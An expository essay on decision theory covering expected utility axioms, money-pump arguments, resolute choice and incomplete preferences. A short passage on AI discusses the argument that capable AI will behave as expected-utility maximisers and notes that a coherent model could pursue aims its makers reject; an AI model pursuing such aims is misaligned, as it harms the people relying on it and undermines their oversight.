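# Consistent agents in decision theory and inconsistent people: what coherence arguments show

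## What decision theory means by a consistent agent

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, from whether to take a bus or a taxi to whether to pursue a large social change. Its normative branch concerns how an agent's preferences should fit together, whatever the agent wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. The orthodox theory is expected utility theory, which describes an ideal agent whose preferences are orderly enough to be represented by a single set of numbers. Philosophers and economists disagree about how closely real agents resemble this ideal and whether they have any reason to.

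Suppose a perfectly reliable being approaches an ideal agent that cares only about preserving forests. It promises to protect an enormous tract of forest permanently if the agent will drop that goal and care about something else. The agent accepts if, by its present standard, it expects more good from accepting than from refusing. A person in the same position would probably hesitate, might refuse however large the tract, and might well give a different answer tomorrow. Whether that makes the person inconsistent depends on what consistency means.

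### Preferences, prospects and utility

Most philosophers take preferring A to B to mean judging A more desirable or more worth choosing. The formal theory starts from a weaker relation, A ≽ B, which means the agent finds A at least as desirable as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold.

Most choices have uncertain results, so an agent ranks prospects. A prospect is a set of possible final outcomes with a probability for each; economists usually call it a "lottery". The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. For someone who enjoys lemonade only on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not a final outcome, because it leaves out the weather.

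But if theorists may split outcomes as finely as they please, they can make any pattern of choice look consistent by counting the situations in any apparent conflict as different. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as distinct only where a rational agent may care about the difference. This keeps the theory from becoming empty, but it requires a view about which differences a rational agent may care about.

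A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a prospect L is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

To rank certain outcomes, we can use almost any numbers, as long as better outcomes get higher ones. But we can't use averages of these numbers to compare gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble comes out higher. But the 5 only marks the top of the ranking, and 10 would mark it equally well. With 10, the averages are 3 and 5, so the second gamble comes out higher. To compare gambles, we need numbers that reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey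 in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, saw that preferences over gambles could provide this information.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences. Below, pA + (1 − p)B is a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

**Completeness** requires that, for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A commuter who prefers either the bus or the taxi, or is indifferent between them, satisfies the axiom for that pair. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is only a disposition to choose, since a person facing two options has to end up with one of them, but not if a preference is a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether an agent should be able to compare making two more people literate with having two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone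 who neither prefers one of these outcomes nor is indifferent between them has a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out.

**Transitivity** requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who breaks this rule for understandable reasons. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But one lump and three do taste different, and the drinker has a sweet tooth, so the drinker prefers three to one. Cyclic preferences like these can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free.

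Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that circular preferences are always irrational. A buyer might notice speed most when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. John Broome replies that Transitivity is part of what "better" means. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change.

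**Continuity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Roughly, no outcome is so bad that an agent should refuse every chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Many people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a very small risk of death, even though they think they would accept no risk of death for $10. Absolute moral prohibitions are harder to reconcile with Continuity. An agent that puts "never kill an innocent person" ahead of every other consideration violates it. Many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone, so the prohibition could determine nearly everything the agent does.

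**Independence** requires that, for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. For example, suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, and a waiter will toss a coin to decide what the diner gets. Tails means bread, and heads means whichever starter the diner has named. The diner should still name soup. How well soup goes with bread doesn't matter, because the diner will never get both. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate Independence and see nothing wrong with their answers, even though the axiom is hard to deny in the abstract.

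### The representation theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any prospects L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is called coherent, or consistent.

Half of the theorem is easy to check, namely that an agent who ranks prospects by expected utility satisfies all four conditions. Completeness and Transitivity hold because numbers fall into a single order. Continuity holds because raising p from 0 to 1 moves the average from the worse outcome to the better one through every value in between. Independence holds because the term (1 − p)EU(C) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The other half is surprising because none of the four conditions refers to degrees of desirability, yet together they guarantee that numbers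 can represent them.

Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the construction works. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the ends of the scale arbitrarily, with u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller prefers the lottery when p is close to 1, prefers Bangkok when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

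That one answer determines every other choice among gambles on the three cities. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5. A 60 per cent chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so a traveller who prefers the Bangkok gamble has broken at least one axiom.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and the two gambles become 3 and 2.8, in the same order as before. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by u′ = au + b, with a positive (here u′ = 4u + 1), much like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales, so that comparison is meaningful, but calling Cardiff five times as good as Amsterdam is not, because that ratio depends on the scale. These utilities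 can't be compared between people either, because two travellers could share all these preferences even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would only dislike it least.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit must judge the chance of bad weather herself. For cases like hers, Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in 1954. It uses more axioms and derives both a utility function and a probability function from preferences alone.

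### What the utility function is

The traveller's preferences explain why Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, not the reverse. Nothing in the theorem supports treating utility as a quantity inside the agent that it consults and tries to raise. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* says that rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, but they need not do the calculation or even have the concept. The theory assesses what a decision procedure produces. The ideal agent with the forests therefore "compares two numbers" only in the sense that its choice matches the one the comparison would give, whether it gets there by arithmetic or by habit.

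Utility is also not the same as money or self-interest. Someone with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it all on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The refusal is consistent as long as u($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × u($0), which is easily true if losing everything would be a disaster. Outcomes can also include the welfare of strangers, or the fact that the agent told a lie, because the axioms require an agent's preferences to fit together but put almost no limit on what it wants.

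### Ought, do and will

People often confuse normative and descriptive claims about the axioms. The normative claim is that rational agents ought to satisfy them. Gustafsson defends this claim, and it could be true even if nobody had ever had consistent preferences. The descriptive claim is that people do satisfy the axioms, at least closely enough for economists to use expected utility to predict and explain choices. Experiments test the descriptive claim directly but bear on the normative one only indirectly, since a common pattern of choice may be a common mistake. Allais's choices count against the theory as a description whether or not it is irrational to make them.

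The predictive reading concerns artificial systems. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Adam Bales sets out an argument that draws on the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this argument, someone can offer any agent that doesn't decide by maximising expected utility a series of trades that guarantees it a loss, so we should expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's) to behave as if it maximised expected utility. Even if the normative claim is right, this conclusion needs the further premise that training, competition or something else will push capable systems towards what rationality requires.

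Tests on current language models provide a little evidence about that premise. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found that these models widely violate the four axioms but comply substantially better when they reason more before answering. The predictive claim would lead one to expect this improvement, but the finding covers only present models, and the trend need not end in full consistency. *Revealed Rationality* also stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, because a model could satisfy every axiom and pursue aims its makers would reject.

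### Omega

Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, use the name Omega for a reliable being like the one in the forest example. Omega is a hypothetical superintelligence best known from Newcomb's problem, where it decides whether to put a million dollars in a box by predicting what the player will choose. For offers like the forest bargain, Omega's honesty matters more than its foresight. The forum post *My Fundamental Question About Omega* describes a being that makes no mistakes, tells no lies and has no feelings about the person in front of it. LessWrong's *Omega troll* adds that, as far as anyone knows, Omega has never left out an important feature of its set-up. Omega can also arrange matters so that a person is exactly 100 times happier about moving from one outcome to a second than from the second to a third. If "happier" here measures strength of preference,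 that is a ratio of utility differences, which the theorem makes meaningful.

These stipulations remove doubt about the deal. Suppose a stranger in the street promises $1 million in return for $5. Anyone who values money in proportion to its amount, and who puts the chance of payment below one in 200,000, can consistently refuse. Their refusal reveals a belief about strangers but little about their preferences. JGWeissman, commenting on *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, argues that the whole point of Omega is to factor out such uncertainty, and that its motives are irrelevant once the puzzle specifies what it will do in every case. LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* applies the same thinking to argument in general. It recommends assuming that every detail goes against your objection, then checking whether you still object. If someone turns down the forest bargain because the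 being might cheat, we still don't know whether they would trade away their goal.

Omega could not exist, and no finite amount of evidence would justify complete trust in it. LessWrong's *Newcomb's problem* answers this complaint for the predictor by replacing Omega with a psychologist who is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the puzzle remains. A similar reply partly works for offers. If the being making the offer is very trustworthy but not perfectly so, accepting has a lower expected value, but a larger offer can make up the difference, provided the agent's utility function assigns a high enough value to some larger offer. The problem is harder with people because they learned to bargain among others who sometimes cheat. A person who sincerely agrees to treat Omega as reliable may still feel distrust and may refuse because of it.

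## How inconsistent preferences can be made to lose money

The best-known defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for something it already had.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job offer in 1955. A candidate has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full post to the associate post, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the associate post to the assistant post for the same reason. But the assistant post pays so much more than the full post that the candidate prefers it. For $20, the dean swaps the full professorship for the assistant one. For another $20, the candidate moves up to the associate post, and for a third $20 gets the full professorship back. The candidate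 is now $60 poorer, holds the original contract, and still prefers the assistant post, so the dean can repeat the trades.

The candidate can't avoid the loss just by being unwilling to pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would pay at least a tiny amount to get it. They could also give up something other than money, as long as they care about it. One payment is enough for a loss, because if only the last swap costs $20, the candidate still ends up with the original contract and $20 less.

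### Seeing the offers coming

This money pump argument assumes that the agent treats each offer as if it were the last. The LessWrong question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the whole series of offers before deciding. Gustafsson agrees that the argument has to work against someone who knows every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality.

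A candidate who knows the whole series of offers can use backward induction, which means predicting their later choices and using those predictions to make earlier ones. Suppose again that only the last swap costs money. If the candidate holds the associate contract, they will pay $20 to get the full professorship back, so accepting that contract means ending up with the full professorship less $20. The candidate would rather keep the assistant post, so they would turn the associate contract down. The dean's opening offer is therefore a choice between the full post and the assistant post. The candidate takes the assistant post and pays nothing.

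A candidate who thinks ahead can avoid losing money in this series of offers, but a more persistent dean can still take their money. *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a dean who makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the candidate refuses. Working back from the end, the candidate finds that refusing at the start leads to the associate post, while accepting leads to the full professorship less $20. They prefer the full professorship even at that price, so they accept all three swaps and pay.

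This calculation is weak because it relies on what the candidate would do after making an irrational choice. Someone who has just chosen irrationally might do so again, or might stop trusting their own judgement. If the candidate expects either, the calculation changes and the dean may get nothing.

### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed this weakness by reversing the order of the offers. The candidate again starts with the full professorship. The dean announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting.

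| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep the contract | Full professorship, less $20 | Associate professorship, by accepting offer 2 |
| 2. Swap for the associate post | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship, by accepting offer 3 |
| 3. Swap for the assistant post | Assistant professorship | Full professorship |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At offer 3, the candidate would swap the full post for the assistant post. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to the assistant post, and the candidate prefers the associate post, so they would accept. Refusing offer 1 would therefore lead to the associate post, and the candidate prefers the full post even after paying $20, so they pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the same contract without paying.

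Gustafsson and Rabinowicz back this up with a proof by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. The candidate would then reach offer 2 still rational and still trusting their own later choices. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 2 as well. The candidate would expect to get the assistant post, although accepting would get them the associate post, which they prefer. So refusing offer 2 is irrational, and the candidate would accept it. But then refusing offer 1 leads to the associate post, which the candidate likes less than paying $20 and keeping the full professorship, so refusing offer 1 is irrational too.

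The proof assumes that the candidate stays rational, and trusts their own rationality, at points they can reach without making a mistake. It assumes nothing about how people behave after mistakes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need no stronger assumption about rationality because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

The sum can also be much larger. Suppose the candidate's preferences are firm enough that a one-cent difference in price never reverses them. The dean can then announce a very long series of offers that cycles through the three posts, with each offer costing a cent more than the next. The same reasoning leads the candidate to accept the first offer, which costs $1,000,000.02.

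Paying at the start looks sensible given what the candidate knows about their later choices. Gustafsson accepts this but criticizes the candidate's set of preferences, because the cycle in it is the only thing that stops the candidate from keeping the contract for free.

### Pumps for gambles

A similar method works against people who violate Independence, as most people do when they face choices like those Allais devised. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) gives an example with simple figures. People choose first between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and then between a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 and a 33 per cent chance of $27,000. Most take the certain $24,000 in the first case and the 33 per cent chance of $27,000 in the second.

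No utility function fits both answers. If we set u($0) = 0, preferring the certain money means that

u($24,000) > 33/34 × u($27,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000)

But preferring the 33 per cent chance of $27,000 means that

0.34 × u($24,000) < 0.33 × u($27,000)

The contradiction remains no matter how much someone values the extra $3,000. A person can consistently choose the $24,000 option both times or the $27,000 option both times, depending on how cautious they are.

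Each gamble in the second choice is the same as a 34 per cent chance of playing the matching gamble in the first, and Yudkowsky uses this to build a money pump. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines the prize. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player prefers the 33 per cent chance of $27,000 and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 34 or less, the player prefers the certain $24,000 and pays another penny to move the switch back.

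A commenter on the post spotted the same gap as in the dean's first series. A player who knows they will switch back has no reason to pay the first penny.

Gustafsson's money pump for Independence exploits players who look ahead. In Yudkowsky's figures, the player starts with setting B, a 33 per cent chance of $27,000. Before the die is thrown, an exploiter offers to go away in exchange for a penny. If the player refuses and the die shows 34 or less, the exploiter will offer to replace the remaining gamble with $24,000. The player knows they would accept, so refusing to pay would leave them with a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. They prefer setting B even after losing a penny, so they pay. If they had turned down both offers, they would have had the same gamble and an extra penny, whatever the die showed.

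Allais's original figures require a different money pump. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble that gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. We can't tell from these answers how such a person would choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, the comparison the simpler pump would exploit.

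Gustafsson therefore adds a coin toss. Heads gives the player the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and tails gives them the gamble with three possible results. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to exchange whichever gamble the player has for the one they prefer to it, for, say, $2, and the player would accept either way. But before the toss, the player's overall chances are the same with or without the exchanges, at 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. Knowing that they would pay $2 for the same odds, the player gives the exploiter $1 in advance to make no offers, although they could have kept that $1 by refusing every offer.

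This version assumes that if money is taken off every prize in a gamble and the odds stay the same, nobody should prefer the reduced gamble to the original. Caution about risk is no reason to reject this assumption. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts an even stronger principle.

Gustafsson finds no true money pump for Continuity. Suppose someone would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to have two candy bars instead of one. That person would pay a fixed price to remove a risk, however close to zero. An exploiter who sold them this protection would still be giving up something, though very little. Some agents who violate Continuity can't be pumped into a sure loss at all. For example, an agent could compare prospects by their chance of the worst outcome and look at the next worst only to break a tie. Such an agent would still satisfy the other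 three axioms. Gustafsson thinks it fanatical to pay any finite price for a tiny change in probability, but he allows that an infinite difference in value might justify it. The case for Continuity is therefore weaker than the case against cyclic preferences.

### Sticking to a plan

All these pumps rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. According to this principle, what it is rational for an agent to do at any point depends only on the options still available.

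The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this principle in favour of resolute choice, in which an agent chooses the best plan at the outset and sticks to it, even if they would abandon it when considering a later choice on its own. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates this with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person starts and becomes addicted, a person who uses backward induction never starts, and a resolute person starts and then stops as planned. A resolute job candidate could likewise decide to refuse all the dean's offers and then do so.

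Gustafsson considers what happens when this candidate is offered the assistant post. If they still prefer it, all things considered, then refusing it means acting against their own judgement. If making the plan has changed their preferences so that they are no longer cyclic, then, as Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan makes it impossible to accept the post, then the candidate had an extra option at the start, which the original series did not include and which the dean could make too expensive to use.

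The philosopher David Gauthier defends the candidate who simply refuses. Keeping to the plan leaves them better off than they would have been without it, which seems a good reason to keep to it. Gustafsson answers that this reason no longer applies at the last offer, when the only alternative to the plan is something the candidate prefers.

His answer is convincing for cyclic preferences. Even while making the plan, the candidate would rather have ended up with the assistant post than the full professorship, so keeping the full professorship was never their best plan, and because their preferences form a cycle, no other plan is best either. The Allais player, however, can rank every plan consistently before the dice roll. Keeping the chance of $27,000 for free is best, paying a penny to keep it is second, and ending up with the chance of $24,000 is worst. A resolute player therefore has a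 clear reason for the plan, and that reason arguably still applies after the first roll.

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma defends Allais's choices by asking whether people value gambles for their own sake or only for their possible outcomes. If they value gambles for their own sake, a player who takes the $24,000 after the first roll is doing what they most want at that moment, and the lost penny does not show that they pursued their ends badly. If only outcomes matter, losing a penny for nothing is a failure, but the player can avoid it by keeping to the plan, because their preference between gambles gives them no independent reason to depart from it. Either way, Allais's choices can be rational. Thoma admits that treating gambles as ends leaves even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty without a defence. Her argument also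 does little to defend the job candidate, whose cyclic preferences are between the outcomes themselves.

The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability for another reason. It argues that in some problems, agents succeed only if their choices take account of branches they are no longer on. The usual examples involve a predictor like Omega, since what an agent would do in one situation can affect what Omega offers it in another. An agent that judges whole policies from the start would escape the Allais pump, but the job candidate would still have no best policy to follow.

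Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He concedes that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require people to be resolute, because it applies to each action separately rather than to a whole course of action.

### What counts as the same outcome

The candidate might instead object that the dean has described the options too crudely. Perhaps "the full professorship less $20" is worse when the candidate could have kept the post without paying. A candidate with a strong enough aversion to being exploited would refuse the opening offer while keeping all three original preferences.

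As explained in the first section, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent is allowed to care about the difference. He argues that a rational agent is not allowed to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped. Once the free contract is out of reach, its loss is a sunk cost. The candidate knows at the first offer that they would not keep the contract even if they refused the offer, so the loss should already count as sunk at that point.

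Other fine distinctions are reasonable. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But they prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences look like a cycle until we count staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home for other reasons as different options.

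The economist Mark Machina used a similar case to argue that options that are no longer available can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat and doesn't want to toss again, although the choice looks the same as before. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it by favouritism. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that preferences for fairness raise much the same problems over time as aversion to risk.

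Regret may explain some Allais choices in a similar way. A commenter on *The Allais Paradox* pointed out that someone who gives up a certain $24,000 and wins nothing knows exactly what they lost, while someone who loses on a 33 per cent chance can tell themselves they would probably have lost anyway. In Yudkowsky's game with the switch, a player who survives the first roll and then loses doesn't have that excuse, because they know that setting A would have paid. A person who dreads this would leave the switch at A and never pay a penny, even though they would choose the 33 per cent chance if a single draw settled everything. Their preferences are consistent once we count regret as part of the outcome. But counting regret doesn't make everyone who chooses this way consistent, since, as Thoma notes, we can imagine an agent who cares only about money and still makes Allais's choices.

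*On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that someone who keeps paying $1 to move from one city to another and back may value the journeys as well as the city where they end up. That is a fair reading of some behaviour, and a person who enjoys the trips is not losing anything. It is harder to say which preferences of this kind are reasonable. Gustafsson admits that his limits on what a rational agent may care about go beyond formal decision theory, so his argument can't persuade someone who thinks it sensible to hate being exploited in itself.

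### Offers without end

Critics have also tried to show that money pumps can exploit consistent agents. In one example, a player receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the player's winnings. The player can stop at any point and keep the money, but a player who never stops must give it all back and pay a fee. Continuing looks better than stopping at every step, so a player can lose money by always acting on a preference for more money over less, which is not an irrational preference.

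Gustafsson again appeals to foresight. If rationality required the player to accept every offer, the player could predict at the start that they would accept them all. They would see that accepting the first offer leads to a loss, and would refuse it. So rationality can't require them to accept every offer.

This reply limits what money pumps can prove. Wherever the player stops, one more step would have paid more, so even a consistent agent has to give up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore can't treat missing out on money as a sign of irrationality. He counts only cases in which an agent knowingly pays an exploiter for something it could have kept by walking away.

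He advises refusing the first offer in the endless series, though he presents this only as a sketch. Any later stopping point would be arbitrary, and a player who reached it would have as much reason to continue as before. The advice is hard to accept because a player who managed to stop after a million offers would be much richer.

### Defending the cycle itself

A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused about what they value. Suppose a committed democrat always prefers the policy that most voters prefer. A third of the voters rank three policies in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds of them then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so the democrat's preferences form a cycle. The money pump still works on the democrat, because it depends only on the order of the preferences and not on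 the reasons for them.

The philosopher Brian Hedden compares a pumped agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agent's earlier and later selves might likewise all be rational and still produce a bad result together. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners end up worse off because they want different things. The candidate's earlier and later selves have the same preferences, and the later ones know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate.

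Arif Ahmed proposes a rule for agents with cyclic preferences, called self-regulation. The agent should avoid, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would reject in a direct choice among all the available plans. The job candidate would never directly choose the full professorship less $20 while the same post was available for free, so the rule tells them to refuse the dean's opening offer and they keep their $20. But the proof by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz still applies, since the candidate will then accept the associate post, which they like less than paying the $20. Ahmed responds that the candidate has at least avoided exploitation. Gustafsson thinks this misses the question, which is whether the preferences are rational, not whether someone who has them can keep some money.

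Gustafsson also describes a series of offers that the rule doesn't block. Suppose the candidate has a ticket that gives an equal chance of each post. After the draw, the dean will offer, for $40, to swap whichever post comes up for the one the candidate prefers to it. The candidate would accept in every case, and so would still have an equal chance of each post, but with $40 less. Before the draw, the dean offers to cancel the swap for $20. The candidate would do better to keep the ticket and pay nothing, but knows they would accept the swap after the draw. Since self-regulation can't help them avoid both losses, they pay the $20.

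### What a successful pump shows

Hardly anyone will meet an exploiter who knows their preferences and has prepared a suitable series of offers, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant. He does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, even where they do no harm. Whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. The situation must be possible, however, and some preferences concern options that no real choice could include together.

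A successful pump therefore exposes a fault in how an agent's preferences fit together, provided that being exploitable is a fault. Rabinowicz questioned that assumption in 2000, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the matter for another paper when they presented the upfront version. Someone who rejects the assumption can agree that the candidate would pay the dean but deny that this makes the candidate's preferences irrational.

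Predicting that an agent with inconsistent preferences will actually lose money requires further evidence about whom it deals with, what those people know about its preferences, and whether it would keep the same preferences after its first loss.

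## Why lacking a preference is not the same as being inconsistent

The job candidate loses money because three preferences conflict. Someone who has no preference between two options has no such conflict, but still breaks Completeness, one of the four axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called this axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of them all and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

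If Aumann was right that rationality does not require complete preferences, a rational agent can have preferences that no single utility function represents. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, but his money pump against cycles of strict preference, such as the candidate's, does not.

### The small-improvement test

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tells indifference apart from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Suppose someone can have either of two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and doesn't mind which. If we add a dollar to one pot, they will want that one, and if we take a dollar out of it instead, they will want the other. They were indifferent between the original pots, because any change in value, however small, gives them a preference.

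Now suppose the person is choosing between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still prefer neither, although they would rather have the egg with the dollar than the egg alone. If so, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

No utility function fits these attitudes if having no preference means having equal utility. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, but the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone. A large enough sum might still produce a preference. The test requires only that there be some small improvement or worsening that doesn't produce one.

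*Money-Pump Arguments* explains why the test matters. If we relabelled all of a consistent agent's indifference as preferential gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit, and the distinction would have no practical content. Gustafsson therefore defines a gap as something that remains after some slight worsening. The book also describes Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the two are equally good. The person may have no preference over a whole range of probabilities.

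Philosophers have used small improvements to argue that preferences can be incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the conditions under which this argument and two variants of it succeed. It finds that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and suggests that a problem arises only if the preferences are complete. In the egg example, if the person's preferences were complete, having no preference would mean being indifferent, and their three attitudes would violate Transitivity. If the person has a preferential gap instead, the attitudes violate only Completeness.

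### Having to choose something

We can't infer from a single choice of the egg whether the person preferred it, was indifferent, or picked arbitrarily because they had neither a preference nor indifference between the options. Completeness still seems automatic to anyone who thinks of a preference as a disposition to choose.

We can distinguish a lack of preference from indifference by looking at several choices together. Thornley imagines a customer at an ice cream shop. On Monday the customer picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has mint with chocolate chips, and the customer picks at random between that and pistachio. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer reliably takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Monday's and Tuesday's choices each look like indifference, but no assignment of utilities fits all three days. We can therefore detect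 incomplete preferences from behaviour, without speculating about what goes on in the customer's head.

### A pump that forces nothing

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with preferential gaps. Applied to Thornley's example, the person starts with the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The person might accept, because they don't prefer the egg to the album. The trader then offers to swap back for a one-dollar fee. The person might accept again, because they don't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. They would then have the egg they started with and one dollar less.

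They might equally well refuse. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step, and this pump isn't forcing. The job candidate could escape the dean only by acting against a preference. The owner of the egg can keep it, or take the album and stop there, without acting against any preference.

Gustafsson nevertheless considers his case for Completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* compelling. The forcing version relies on a principle of precaution, which says roughly that an agent should avoid facing a later choice that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. This is hard to accept for an agent that controls the later choice, because someone who can count on themselves to refuse the one-dollar fee has no reason to fear hearing the offer.

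### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes a general policy for agents with incomplete preferences: never choose an option you consider strictly worse than one you have already turned down. A person who gave up the egg for the album would then refuse to pay a dollar to get the egg back. They would keep the album, which they like no less than the egg minus a dollar.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences. If it did, it would be less attractive. Suppose an agent can either take A now or choose between X and Y later.

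1. Suppose the agent goes on, and the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy must forbid the option it prefers, say X, and leave it with Y.
2. The policy forbids X only if the agent strictly prefers A to X.
3. The agent also prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it prefers A to Y.
4. Both later options are therefore worse than A. An agent that knew about the later choice would have seen this and taken A at the start.
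5. This contradicts the assumption that the agent went on, so the conflict never arises.

The same reasoning extends to longer series with more options. It requires that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can use backward induction. Thornley doesn't think the last two conditions weaken his case, since a loss caused by ignorance or poor reasoning needn't be due to the agent's preferences.

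The policy also violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still available matter. Whether the person may take the egg less a dollar depends on whether they once had the egg for free. Resolute choice violates the principle too. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice, since they may have to carry out a plan they would now rather abandon. Thornley's policy avoids this problem because the agent never prefers to break the policy.

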